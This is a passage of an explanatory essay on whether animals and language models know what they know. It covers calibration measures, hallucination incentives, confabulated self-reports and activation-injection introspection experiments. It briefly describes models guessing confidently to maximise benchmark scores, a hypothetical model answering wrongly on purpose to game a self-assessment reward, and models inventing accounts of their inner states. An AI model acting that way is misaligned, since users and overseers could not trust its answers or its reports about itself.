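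To see why this comparison matters, suppose a monkey remembers the picture half the time and otherwise guesses among four pictures. It will get 62.5% of compulsory tests right, 50% from memory and a quarter of the other 50% by luck. If it declines tests at random, it will also get 62.5% right on the tests it takes, but if it declines whenever it has forgotten, it will get all of them right. Declining many tests doesn't show that the monkey knows when it has forgotten, since it may just like the other food. To show that, it must decline more often when it has forgotten than when it remembers.

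Other experiments tried to rule out simpler explanations. If the way out appears together with the test, the monkey might just be avoiding pictures that look hard. Experimenters have therefore also offered the choice before or after the test, as *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* describes. Nate Kornell, Lisa Son and Herbert Terrace had monkeys answer first and bet afterwards. The monkeys saw six pictures, then nine, one of which had been among the six. They had to touch that one and then choose between two symbols. One symbol gave a large reward for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, and the other gave a small reward either way. The monkeys took the risky bet more often when they had been right.

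In other studies, monkeys tended to decline a memory test when the experimenter had shown them no picture to remember. Templer, Brown and Hampton (2018), in *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, showed monkeys five pictures in a row and asked which of two had come first. The monkeys made more mistakes when the two had appeared close together in the sequence, and they were also more likely to avoid these tests.

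The philosopher Peter Carruthers had already argued in 2008 that the earlier results, such as Smith's and Hampton's, do not require an animal to think about its own mind. A monkey may have memories of different strengths. When it remembers the picture well, it strongly expects to get the better food if it takes the test. When it remembers the picture badly, its expectation is weak, and the certain but duller food looks more attractive. On this account, the monkey is thinking only about pictures and food, and it weighs one food against another as it might when choosing between a tree where it has often found fruit and one where it has found fruit once.

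This explanation covers most of the results, including the bets and the trials with no picture, where the monkey would have nothing to base an expectation on. Carruthers might not like it, but the same explanation may also fit the man with the parcel, who may stop simply because he doesn't expect the parcel to arrive. Stopping alone would not distinguish him from the monkey, and if we hesitate to explain his behaviour this way, it is mostly because he can tell us that he doesn't know the address.

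Hampton (2019) still argues that monkeys are sometimes metacognitive, and that some of this ability seems to rest on introspection of private mental states. Others disagree, and the mechanism remains in dispute. Singh and colleagues think that progress in research on animals eventually required neural evidence as well as behaviour. If so, researchers could get evidence beyond behaviour, even about animals that cannot talk.

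The monkey experiments show that Schank and Owens were wrong to say "probably only humans" if they meant that only humans act differently according to whether they know something. They may still be right if they meant that only humans have thoughts about their own knowledge. I think the experiments refute the remark that we have no way of finding out about dogs, or at least show how someone could begin.

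### Calibration and sensitivity

We can test people and machines more exactly if they can state how confident they are. Suppose we ask someone a hundred questions and have her state her confidence in each answer as a percentage. Two properties of these percentages matter, and they are easy to confuse.

- Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the actual rate of correct answers. If she is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers that she gives with 70% confidence are right.
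- Metacognitive sensitivity is how well her confidence separates her right answers from her wrong ones. If she is sensitive, she is more confident when she is right.

The monkeys showed some sensitivity. Nobody can say whether they were calibrated, because they gave no percentages.

Two hypothetical systems each answer 60 of the 100 questions correctly. System A assigns 60% confidence to every answer. System B assigns 99% to every right answer and 90% to every wrong one.

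| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60 | 60 |
| Confidence when right | 60% | 99% |
| Confidence when wrong | 60% | 90% |
| Average confidence | 60% | 95.4% |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one (ties count half) | 50% | 100% |
| Average squared error of the confidence | 0.24 | 0.324 |

System A is perfectly calibrated but has no sensitivity. It gives every answer 60% confidence, and 60% of its answers are right, so even a user who has seen its record can't tell from its confidence which answers to trust. System B is badly calibrated, because none of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. But its sensitivity is perfect, so a user who has seen its record can learn to accept the answers marked 99% and reject the rest.

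The last row of the table gives a common overall score, for which lower is better. The score is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). System A scores better, although only System B's confidence contains any information about which answers are right. A single score can therefore hide what Schank and Owens were asking about.

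Sensitivity has a complication of its own. It is usually easier to tell right answers from wrong ones when the task is easier, so a person with good hearing may seem to know her own mind better than a person with bad hearing. Psychologists correct for this with signal detection theory. Suppose a listener has to say whether a recording contains a faint tone. She says yes on 84% of the recordings that contain it (hits) and on 16% of those that don't (false alarms). Her ability at the task is

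d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve. Here z is about 1 for the hits and −1 for the false alarms, so d′ is about 2.

She also rates her confidence after each answer. Researchers then calculate meta-d′, the d′ a listener would need to produce these ratings if her confidence made full use of the evidence behind her answers. If her d′ and meta-d′ are both 2, her confidence used all of that evidence. If her meta-d′ is only 1, the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is 0.5, and her confidence reflects her accuracy only as well as we would expect from someone with half her ability. The ratio lets us compare listeners with good and bad hearing. Researchers have applied similar measures to language models, with mixed results.

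A good ratio does not rule out Carruthers's objection, because confidence can track accuracy through first-order evidence alone, as Singh and colleagues point out. A loud tone makes a listener both more accurate and more confident, whether or not she thinks about her own hearing.

High sensitivity does not guarantee sensible behaviour either. Suppose System B's rule is to decline to answer whenever its confidence is below 50%. It will never decline, and it will give 40 wrong answers in every hundred. If the threshold is raised to 95%, it will answer only the 60 questions that it gets right. Someone who watched it without seeing the percentages would think it unaware of its own ignorance in the first case and excellent at recognising it in the second, although its confidence in each answer was the same in both.

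## Do language models know what they know?

Experimenters can ask a language model, but not a monkey, how likely its answer is to be right. They can also look at the probability the network computes for each token it might produce next. If it gives the token "B" a probability of 0.8 on a multiple-choice question, that number is a kind of confidence, even if the model's answer doesn't include it.

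### The 2022 experiments

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied four models at the AI company Anthropic, the largest of which had 52 billion weights. Most of the tests used models trained only to predict text. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models were well calibrated, but calibration and accuracy both fell when the experimenters replaced one option with "none of the above".

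Open questions have no list of options, so Kadavath and colleagues proceeded in three steps:

1. The model answers a question, for example from a trivia quiz.
2. The experimenters show it the question and the proposed answer, and ask whether the answer is true or false.
3. They record the probability that the model gives to "True", which they call P(True).

This was harder for the models, which tended to rate their own answers as plausible. But P(True) still separated right answers from wrong ones. It worked better in larger models, and better still when the prompt included several other answers the model had given to the same question.

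P(True) is not quite self-knowledge. The models were judging whether an answer was right, which is a fact about the world, and they could not tell that the answer was their own. They were like a teacher marking an unsigned exam paper that he wrote years ago and has forgotten.

Kadavath and colleagues came closer with a second experiment, in which they trained models to predict, from a question alone, their probability of answering it correctly. They call this probability P(IK), for "I know". If a model gets a question right in seven attempts out of ten, the ideal prediction is 0.7. Models trained on trivia could also partly predict which arithmetic and programming problems they would get right, although their probabilities were poorly calibrated there. The predictions also rose when the experimenters supplied a document containing the answer, which they had never done in training.

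Kadavath and colleagues worried that a model might be learning how hard a question is in general rather than whether it knows the answer. So they compared two models of roughly equal ability that were trained on different text. Each was slightly better at predicting its own success than the other's.

Most people now use models that have been further trained for conversation and that state their confidence in words or percentages. These statements are cruder than the underlying probabilities. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment in which over 75% of models' ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on three numbers. A scale from 0 to 20 gave more informative ratings. In most studies they survey, models were overconfident, at least on difficult tasks. The exceptions include some football forecasts, where models' confidence distinguished right predictions from wrong ones better than people's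 did, but such experiments often used fewer than fifty questions.

### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The correct date is in autumn. Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations. Three different dates are good evidence that the model did not know, so it is puzzling that it never declined to answer.

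Language models get some facts wrong because they never learned them. A model can learn spelling from examples because spelling has patterns, but it can't work out a person's birthday from their name. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has only been trained to predict text should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

This does not explain why a model would hide its ignorance, which Kalai and colleagues blame on the way models are scored. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, usually give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even guessing a birthday at random earns 1/365 of a point on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. So a model that admits ignorance will score worse than an otherwise identical model that always guesses. *On the Fundamental Limits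 of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, and adds that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident ones.

Santosh Vempala, in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposes taking points off for errors. If a wrong answer costs k points, the expected score for a guess is

p − k(1 − p),

which is above zero only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). With a penalty of one point, guessing pays when the model is more than 50% likely to be right, and with a penalty of three points, when it is more than 75% likely.

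| Chance of being right | "I don't know" | Guess, no penalty | Guess, penalty of 1 | Guess, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0.1 | −0.8 | −2.6 |
| 40% | 0 | 0.4 | −0.2 | −1.4 |
| 60% | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 80% | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but how much it explains depends on how far developers train and select models for such scores. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, point out that one common kind of training has the same flaw. It rewards only correct final answers, so "I don't know" and a confident mistake both earn zero.

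If the explanation is right, a wrong guess is poor evidence that a model cannot tell what it knows. A student who answers every question on an exam that doesn't penalize wrong answers may know exactly which answers she made up. To find out, her teacher could deduct marks for wrong answers and see whether she leaves blank the questions she can't answer.

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) did roughly this in *I-CALM*, using questions about obscure facts. They told models that a right answer would earn 1 point, a wrong one would lose 1, and "I don't know" would earn 0.4. On these terms, answering scores better on average than declining only when the model is more than 70% likely to be right. Their prompt also asked for a confidence rating and listed principles such as telling the truth. Whenever a model declined, they made it guess, to see whether it would have been wrong. The table shows how OpenAI's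 GPT-5 mini did under three sets of instructions. The last column is calculated from the other figures and applies the same points to all three sets, although only the third set mentioned them to the model.

| Instructions | Questions answered | Wrong among those answered | Right answers given | Wrong answers withheld | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just answer | 97% | 53% | 99% | 5% | −0.05 |
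| Say "I don't know" when uncertain | 29% | 22% | 47% | 88% | 0.45 |
| Points, confidence and principles | 56% | 36% | 81% | 64% | 0.34 |

With the full instructions, GPT-5 mini withheld 64% of the answers that would have been wrong and only 19% of those that would have been right, so it was clearly not declining at random. But it still answered too often given the scoring, since it could have averaged 0.40 by never answering. It resembles System B in the earlier example, which had informative confidence but a bad rule for using it. An observer who had seen only its responses under the first set of instructions would have thought it could barely tell what it didn't know.

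### Does confidence affect what a model does?

A model could produce sensible confidence percentages but ignore them when deciding whether to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind with four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B. The models first answered 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions with four options each, and the experimenters recorded the probability each model gave its chosen option. The models then saw the same questions with declining to answer as a fifth option.

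The less confident a model had been in the first round, the more likely it was to decline to answer in the second. The experimenters controlled for each question's difficulty, measured by how often GPT-4o got it right in twenty attempts. They also tested rival explanations, such as the question's topic, and found that confidence had an effect about ten times as large. When they told the models to decline below a stated level of confidence and varied that level, the models declined accordingly.

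A correlation like this might have a hidden common cause, so Kumaran and colleagues also intervened inside Gemma. They averaged its activations over 25 correctly answered questions where it was confident and 25 where it was not, then subtracted one average from the other. Gemma declined less often when they added this difference to its activations on new questions, and more often when they subtracted it.

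This is better evidence than any list of replies, but the way Kumaran and colleagues chose the questions weakens it. They counted Gemma as confident when the probability of its best answer was far above the probability of declining. The numbers they added may therefore reflect Gemma's tendency to decline as well as any sense of being right. They found that the intervention worked mainly by moving probability from declining to the real answers, but changing only the tendency to decline would also have moved it.

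They also left out a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it declined only 4% of the questions. In the others, confidence seems to influence whether the model answers or declines. The chemist in the first section changed her mind about a program because nothing in its code registered a missing fact. She would have less reason to change her mind about Gemma after looking inside it.

### Knowing which questions are hard

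In *I-CALM* and the DeepMind experiments, the models could indicate, to some extent, which answers were right. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, measured this ability in more capable models. They asked each model a trivia question and, in a separate conversation, whether it knew the answer. They then calculated d′ from the replies, counting a hit when a model claimed to know something it had answered correctly and a false alarm when it claimed to know something it had got wrong. A d′ of 0 is chance, and they regard 1 as moderate. The third column of figures below is derived from the other columns, which they report.

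| Model | Right answers | Claimed to know | Claimed to know, among questions it got wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 93% | 77% | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% | 88% | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 82% | 53% | 0.95 |

GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were about equally sensitive and differed mainly in how readily they claimed to know an answer. Claude was more cautious, but it correctly answered 82% of the questions it had claimed not to know. The developers of all three models have since released stronger ones, which may do better.

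A d′ of about 1 is well above chance, but a model could reach it without knowing anything about itself in particular. Suppose a pub quiz has 50 easy questions, which each player has a 90% chance of getting right, and 50 hard ones, which each player has a 20% chance of getting right. Nora can see which questions look hard, so she predicts that she will get all the easy ones right and all the hard ones wrong. A stranger could make the same predictions about her. On average, she gets 55 questions right and 45 wrong. She predicted she would get 45 of the 55 right, and also 5 of the 45 she got wrong. Her d′ is about 2.1, more than twice that of any model in the table.

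Nora would show knowledge of her own mind if she correctly predicted where her results would differ from those of most players. If she once lived in Ouagadougou, she should expect to know the capital of Burkina Faso, even though most of the other players don't. If she never watches football, she should expect to fail football questions that the others find easy.

Moran and Whiting looked for departures of this kind in 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on six benchmarks that covered general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming. They asked each model yes-or-no questions, such as whether it could answer without a helpful passage. They then compared the models in pairs to see whether, when one said yes to a question and the other said no, the one that said yes was more likely to get it right.

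The effect was rarely large. Measured by Kendall's τ, which is 0 when two rankings are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly, it averaged 0.037 on general-knowledge questions and at most 0.072 on the benchmarks whose averages appear in the paper's main results. Outside mathematics, even this small effect disappeared among models of similar ability. The models agreed fairly well on which factual questions looked hard, and differed mainly in how hard a question had to look before they answered no.

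Their shared sense of difficulty was not especially accurate either. On the general-knowledge questions, it had a correlation of 0.59 with how hard the questions were for the models. Without the questions on which nearly all the models agreed, the correlation fell to 0.23. More confident models were not reliably more accurate, so the models did not seem to know how they compared with one another either. This is perhaps less surprising given that the survey by Liu and colleagues also found that models struggle to adjust their confidence as people do after doing badly.

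Moran and Whiting also compared each model's own judgement with the average judgement of all the models. In six of seven comparisons, the average was better at predicting what the model would get right. On general knowledge, when a question Claude 3 Haiku got right was paired with one it got wrong, the group's average rating was higher for the right one 75% of the time, while Haiku's own rating was higher only 62% of the time. This is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it looks, because averaging many judgements cancels out individual mistakes. A panel of quiz players might predict Nora's score better than she could, even if she knew some things about herself that they did not.

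The pairwise result is harder to explain away, but it relies on yes-or-no answers, which don't show whether a model is fairly sure or very sure. The models also tend to get the same questions right, with one common factor accounting for about 68% of the variation in their performance on general knowledge. This makes it difficult to tell whether a model is predicting its own score or the others'. Kadavath and colleagues avoided some of this problem by using models that had learned from different text, and they found a small advantage for self-prediction. But they had trained those models to make the predictions, whereas Moran and Whiting asked models without training them for the task.

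Knowing which questions are hard is still useful. A user who wants fewer false answers about obscure people will not care whether the model declines because it lacks the fact or because such facts are generally hard to get right. People also judge by cues, as when a student decides she knows a chapter because it looks familiar. But her cue depends on her own history, since the chapter would not look familiar to a classmate who had not read it. Both students would make the same judgement if they relied only on how obscure a question looks. That judgement is knowledge about the question, and so first-order knowledge, even when a model expresses it as "I don't know".

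### Training a model to judge itself

Park and colleagues tried to train self-knowledge into small models. They made many copies of a model, each with small random changes to its weights, and asked every copy both kinds of question. When a copy claimed to know an answer, it earned two points if the answer was right and none if it was wrong. It earned one point otherwise. They then moved the original's weights towards those of the higher-scoring copies and repeated the process. They had to reward right answers as well as accurate self-assessment, because a model rewarded only for accurate self-assessment could get every question wrong on purpose and truthfully deny knowing the answers.

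Qwen2.5 3B's d′ rose from 0.29 to 1.02, slightly above that of the much larger commercial models, although it answered only about half the questions correctly. Gemma3 4B's d′ rose from 0.04 to 0.92. The models also improved on other sets of questions and in languages other than English.

These gains could come from a better sense of which trivia questions are hard, so Park and colleagues added a control. They taught a model some invented facts, then trained it to judge itself on ordinary trivia. Its judgements about the invented facts also improved, though it had never practised making them. General difficulty is unlikely to explain this, because other models' experience could not show whether this one had learned a made-up fact. The model may still have relied on familiarity, since learning the invented facts also made the invented names familiar. But that cue would depend on the model's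 own history, as the student's does. This result is therefore better evidence of self-knowledge than a high d′ on trivia, though comparing two models taught different invented facts would be a cleaner test.

### Reasoning first

Many recent models are trained to reason, which means that they write out their working before they answer. Liu and colleagues mostly find in their survey that this training does not make models better judges of themselves. In one study, leading models predicted their own success better than chance, but the reasoning models did no better than the others. In another, long working improved the answers but made it harder for the models to tell which were right, although that study used only puzzles about manipulating digits. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 also could not judge the length of its own working.

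Moran and Whiting cite other researchers who found that a model's confidence becomes more accurate the longer it reasons before stating it. Their own results in mathematics suggest how this might happen. Differences in confidence did help to predict which of two equally accurate models would solve a mathematics problem, but almost entirely when only one was a reasoning model. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often solved it first and then reported how it went.

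Moran and Whiting do not count this as the self-knowledge they were looking for, which is assessing an ability without using it. That may be too strict as a general rule, since people who want to know whether they can lift a suitcase usually try. But the man in Schank and Owens's example knows before he starts that he lacks a fact, which saves him the work. A model that must finish a problem to find out whether it can solve it saves no work, though it may still spare the user a wrong answer.

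## Can a machine's reports about its inner states be trusted?

An experimenter can easily check a model's claim to know a fact by asking for the fact, but claims about what the model is thinking, or how it arrived at an answer, are much harder to check. Language models learn from text in which people often describe their own minds, such as novels, diaries and letters to advice columns. A model can therefore write "I hesitated between two answers" at a suitable moment whether or not anything in its network resembled hesitation. Lindsey (2025) concludes in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that conversation alone cannot distinguish real introspection from invention.

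Denials are not much better evidence, because training can also teach a model to say that it has no thoughts. Such a denial may be true, but the model would probably make it even if it did have thoughts.

### Confabulation in people

People also give false accounts of themselves. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected many examples in a 1977 paper, *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one experiment, shoppers judged the quality of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When the experimenters asked them why, nobody mentioned the position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have affected their choice.

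Nisbett and Wilson thought the shoppers were guessing rather than lying, using the same everyday theories about why people like stockings that a bystander would use. This is confabulation, a sincere-sounding account of one's own states or reasons that those states or reasons did not produce. A confabulated account can still be true, because a shopper who guessed that she had chosen a pair for its softness could have guessed correctly.

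Nisbett and Wilson's claim was mainly about whether people know the causes of their behaviour. They accepted that people usually know what they are feeling and paying attention to. A shopper can be wrong about why she chose the pair of stockings on the right and still know that her feet hurt. A machine might likewise be better at reporting its present state than at explaining its answers.

### Three accounts of self-knowledge

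Philosophers disagree about how people know their own minds. Singh and colleagues sketch the main theories, which are easiest to compare through an example. Suppose a woman believes it will rain this afternoon.

- Inner sense: she detects the belief itself, by something like perception turned inwards or by forming a thought about it.
- Inference: she works out what she believes as she would work out what somebody else believes. She notices that she has picked up her umbrella and concludes that she expects rain.
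- Transparency: she does not examine her mind at all. When someone asks whether she believes that it will rain, she looks at the clouds, decides that it will, and says that she believes it.

A language model can easily satisfy the inference account, since it can read what it has already written, although anyone else with the transcript can do the same. It can satisfy the transparency account almost as easily. If a user asks whether it believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia, it can answer the question about Canberra and put "I believe" in front. But this method does not reveal the reasons behind a belief or choice. Examining the stockings for longer would not have shown the shoppers that position had influenced them.

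Inner sense is the most demanding requirement, because the network would need some activations that represent other activations, for example as unusual or as the result of a guess. A report that merely depends on activations is not enough, since everything a network does depends on them. Singh and colleagues give the example of a model that judges whether a text is positive or negative. The model uses its internal representation of the text's mood, but nobody would say it is introspecting.

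### What an introspective report needs

Jack Lindsey works at Anthropic, where he could record and alter the activations of the company's Claude models. He counts a model's description of its own internal state as introspective only if it meets four criteria.

- Accuracy. The description must be true.
- Grounding. It must depend causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer (the standard type of language model) is right, but it learned to say this in training and did not inspect its own architecture.
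- Internality. The state must not affect the description by way of the model's own output. If a model notices that it has mentioned the sea in every sentence and concludes that it is preoccupied with the sea, it has only read its own transcript.
- Metacognitive representation. The model must register that it is in the state before it says so, or while it does. Lindsey imagines stimulating a network so that it tends to say "love". When someone asks what it is thinking about, it begins "I am thinking about", as anyone might, and the stimulation supplies the last word. The sentence may be true, but the model had recognised nothing until it finished it.

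Reports can fail on internality without anyone noticing at first. In 2025 Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan reported that a model, after writing a sentence, could correctly identify its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the surrounding program picks the next token. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this by Siyuan Song and colleagues. The model generally reported a high temperature when asked for a crazy sentence, whatever the setting was, and a low one when asked for a factual sentence. It was also no better at judging the temperature than a different model that read the same prompt and sentence.

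So the model did not have privileged access to its temperature. Privileged access is access to one's own states that an outside observer with the same public evidence lacks. A person seems to have it for hunger, which others can only infer from what the person says, how they look or when they last ate.

### Injecting a thought

To show that a report depends on an internal state, an experimenter has to know what the state is and be able to change it. Lindsey did both by creating the state himself.

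1. He asked a model to talk about a word, such as "constellations", and recorded its activations at one layer just before it replied.
2. He subtracted its average activations for other words. The difference is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents the concept.
3. In a new conversation, he told the model that he could inject thoughts into its network and would do so on half of the trials.
4. He asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. On injection trials, he added the vector to the model's activations from just before the question until the end of the reply.
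5. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged the replies. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought, named the right concept, and reported the thought before mentioning the concept in any other way.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best of the nine models he tested. At the most favourable layer and injection strength, they succeeded on about 20% of the injection trials. In 100 trials without an injection, they never claimed to detect one. Anthropic has since released several stronger models.

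The yes-or-no question makes this test better than asking a model what it is thinking about. A vector for constellations might well make a model talk about constellations, but it has no obvious connection with the idea of having been injected. The vector might, however, make the model more likely to say yes to any question, so Lindsey injected vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions that it normally answered with "no". It did not say yes more often. The model might also claim to detect a thought just so that it could mention the concept. To test this, he invited it to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, and it still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials.

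Most injections failed. The model usually missed weak ones. With the vector for "ocean", it once denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. Stronger injections overwhelmed it, and with "vegetables" it only remarked that fruit and vegetables were good for it. Even the successful replies contained details the model may have invented. With "constellations", Opus 4.1 described Orion and the Big Dipper appearing vividly, which the experiment could not confirm.

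In another experiment, Lindsey asked the model what word came to mind when it read a sentence, and forced it to reply with an unrelated word such as "bread". He then asked whether it had meant to say this, without asking about an injection. It usually said that the word was an accident. But if he had injected "bread" into its activations before the forced reply, it more often said that it had meant to say it. Injecting an unrelated word instead, or injecting "bread" after the reply, had no such effect.

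This suggests that the model judged whether it had meant the word partly by using its earlier activations, so the judgement was internal and grounded. But when it accepted the word, it also invented a reason why bread had come to mind. The shoppers similarly knew which stockings they had chosen but not why.

### What do the models detect?

Lindsey counted a reply as a success only if the model both detected the injection and named the concept. Detecting an injection and naming the concept may be separate abilities. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large models that anyone can download, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the layer where each did best, Qwen detected 54% of injections and Llama 32%, but neither named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer.

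When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time, and "apple" was also Llama's most common mistake. The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever concept Lederman and Mahowald had injected. If the models had had partial access to the concept, we would expect near misses, such as "lake" for "ocean".

The right guesses also came later in the reply than the wrong ones. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection at the end of the question, Qwen detected it about as often as before, but for injections at the later layers it mentioned the right concept much less often. Right guesses therefore probably come more from the vector pushing the model towards a word than from any recognition, which is the same problem as with "love". Lederman and Mahowald think that the models do sense something unusual and then make up what it is. They compare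 this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people.

Their detection results also need some caution. On 29% of trials at one of the better settings, an injection led Qwen to say it felt as though it had hands. On 16% of coherent trials, it said yes when they asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. But at the best settings, it reported injections in itself more often than it made any of these other claims, so a tendency to say yes to strange questions does not fully explain those reports.

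Singh and colleagues question what models detect in Lindsey's experiment, where "my activations were altered" and "something is unusual" were true on exactly the same trials. They therefore added a condition in which they told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but injected nothing. Lindsey's main result had replicated in Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, but both models often reported these prompts as injections.

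This could be partly because the models had only two answers to choose from, and an injection may have seemed closer to the truth than no intervention. But they did no better when Singh and colleagues added a third option, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama performed near chance, and Qwen mostly answered that there had been no intervention. Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models, because only Anthropic can alter their activations.

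These failures show that the models could not tell where the disturbance came from, but the models may still have had some awareness of it. A man who wakes up dizzy knows that he is dizzy, even if he doesn't know whether wine or a fever caused it. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could monitor its states without knowing their source, but they argue that even perfect detection would not prove monitoring. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grew too large, and nobody would call that introspection. Singh and colleagues therefore want evidence about how the network produces the report.

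### A look at the mechanism

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces how Gemma 3 27B detects an injection, and identifies two main stages. In the layers just after the injection, many patterns of activity each respond to a disturbance in a particular direction. Together they suppress a smaller set of later patterns, which Macar and colleagues call gates. The gates normally push the model to answer "no", and when they are suppressed enough, the model says it has detected a thought.

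They tested this by changing the gates' activity. When they injected a concept but reset the gates to their normal activity, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they injected nothing but copied in the gates' activity from an injection trial, the model reported an injection up to 25% of the time. Resetting the gates did much less harm to the model's ability to name the concept, which depended on largely separate processes in later layers. This fits Lederman and Mahowald's results.

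The mechanism also does more than push a model towards saying "yes". If the effect were only a push in one direction, then whenever adding a vector to the activations made "yes" more likely, adding the opposite vector would make it less likely. But for 23% of the pairs of easily detected concepts that Macar and colleagues tried, both the vector and its opposite triggered detection.

Gemma's reports of injections therefore seem to be grounded and internal. It is less clear whether they involve inner sense, because the mechanism could still be like an elaborate smoke alarm, which responds to smoke from many sources but has no idea that it is detecting smoke. Macar and colleagues also warn that injection is very artificial and that the same mechanism may not support other kinds of self-report.

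They also found that how readily the model reports an injection depends heavily on its training. The table compares three versions of Gemma, the last of which they made by removing a direction in the activations that leads the model to refuse requests.

| Version of Gemma 3 27B | Reported an injection when there was one | Reported an injection when there was none |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only to predict text | about 40% | 42% |
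| Trained for conversation | 11% | 0% |
| Trained for conversation, refusal removed | 64% | 7% |

The first version's reports are no guide to whether an injection took place, since it claimed to detect injections just as often when there were none. In tests on another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, the ability to detect injections appeared after the model was trained on comparisons between preferred and rejected replies, but not after it was trained only to imitate good replies.

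The conversational model answered "no" to most injections, but after a small change it detected most of them. Macar and colleagues think that training to refuse requests also teaches models to deny having thoughts. Questioning alone would have made the model seem far less sensitive to its own state than it was.

### Can a model predict itself better than others can?

Injection is an unusual event, so researchers have also tested whether models know how they normally behave. In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. They trained a second model on records of the first model's behaviour to make the same predictions. The first model's predictions were more accurate. They took this as evidence of privileged access.

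Song and colleagues objected in 2025 that models are generally better at predicting models similar to them, and that a model is most similar to itself. If Nora, the quiz player, had an identical twin who grew up in the same house and read the same books, the twin could predict Nora's score rather well without access to her mind. Song and colleagues tested models on knowledge of language and found no advantage for self-prediction beyond what this similarity would explain.

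A model may also predict its reply by starting to compute it and using the result. Singh and colleagues accept that this would give the model privileged access, since an outsider cannot run its network. But the model would not need to represent anything about its own states. Lindsey similarly thinks that models predict themselves better than others can, because they have access to their own learned abstractions, but that this does not require awareness of their own processing.

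Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make decisions by weighting different features. The weights were randomly generated, so nobody could guess them. A model choosing between flats, for example, might learn to give a lot of weight to ceiling height and very little to noise. The models could then report these weights fairly accurately without seeing any of their own choices, and further training made the reports more accurate.

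This is stronger evidence of privileged access than Binder's, because the weights were chosen at random and the models could not have inferred them from the question or from general knowledge about what people want from a flat. The shoppers may have relied on that kind of general knowledge about stockings. But Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have stored a fact about their preferences during training and later recalled it. Similarly, someone can know that she is stingy by remembering it, without observing herself being stingy at the time.

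Jan Betley and colleagues found something similar when they trained models to take risks or to write insecure code. The models could describe these tendencies, although their training had not included descriptions of them.

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, compared more recent models without training them to predict themselves. Their benchmark, Introspect-Bench, includes four tasks:

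- predict a particular word, from the first to the tenth, of one's own reply to a prompt
- predict one's choice in an ethical dilemma after long reasoning
- work out which of five similar questions led to a reply
- write clues from which another copy of the same model can guess a secret word

The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. On average, they predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it (p = 0.021), and Naphade and colleagues conclude that the models have privileged access. But their comparison does not rule out Song's explanation, because each model resembles itself more than it resembles the others. The clue-writing task is especially open to this objection, since two copies of a model will make the same associations. It was also very easy, and nearly every model scored above 90%.

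Naphade and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 dilemmas and asked it to choose after reasoning, to choose immediately, and to predict immediately what it would choose after reasoning. Its predictions were closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate choices were. The researchers see this as access to its own later decisions. However, the request for a prediction may just have made the model consider the dilemma more carefully, as a person asked the same question probably would.

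Naphade and colleagues' own account of the mechanism seems to support this simpler explanation. Asking Qwen3-32B for a prediction made it draw more evenly on the different parts of the dilemma. They conjecture that this broadens its analysis, which would improve the decision even without self-knowledge.

### Reading and changing activations

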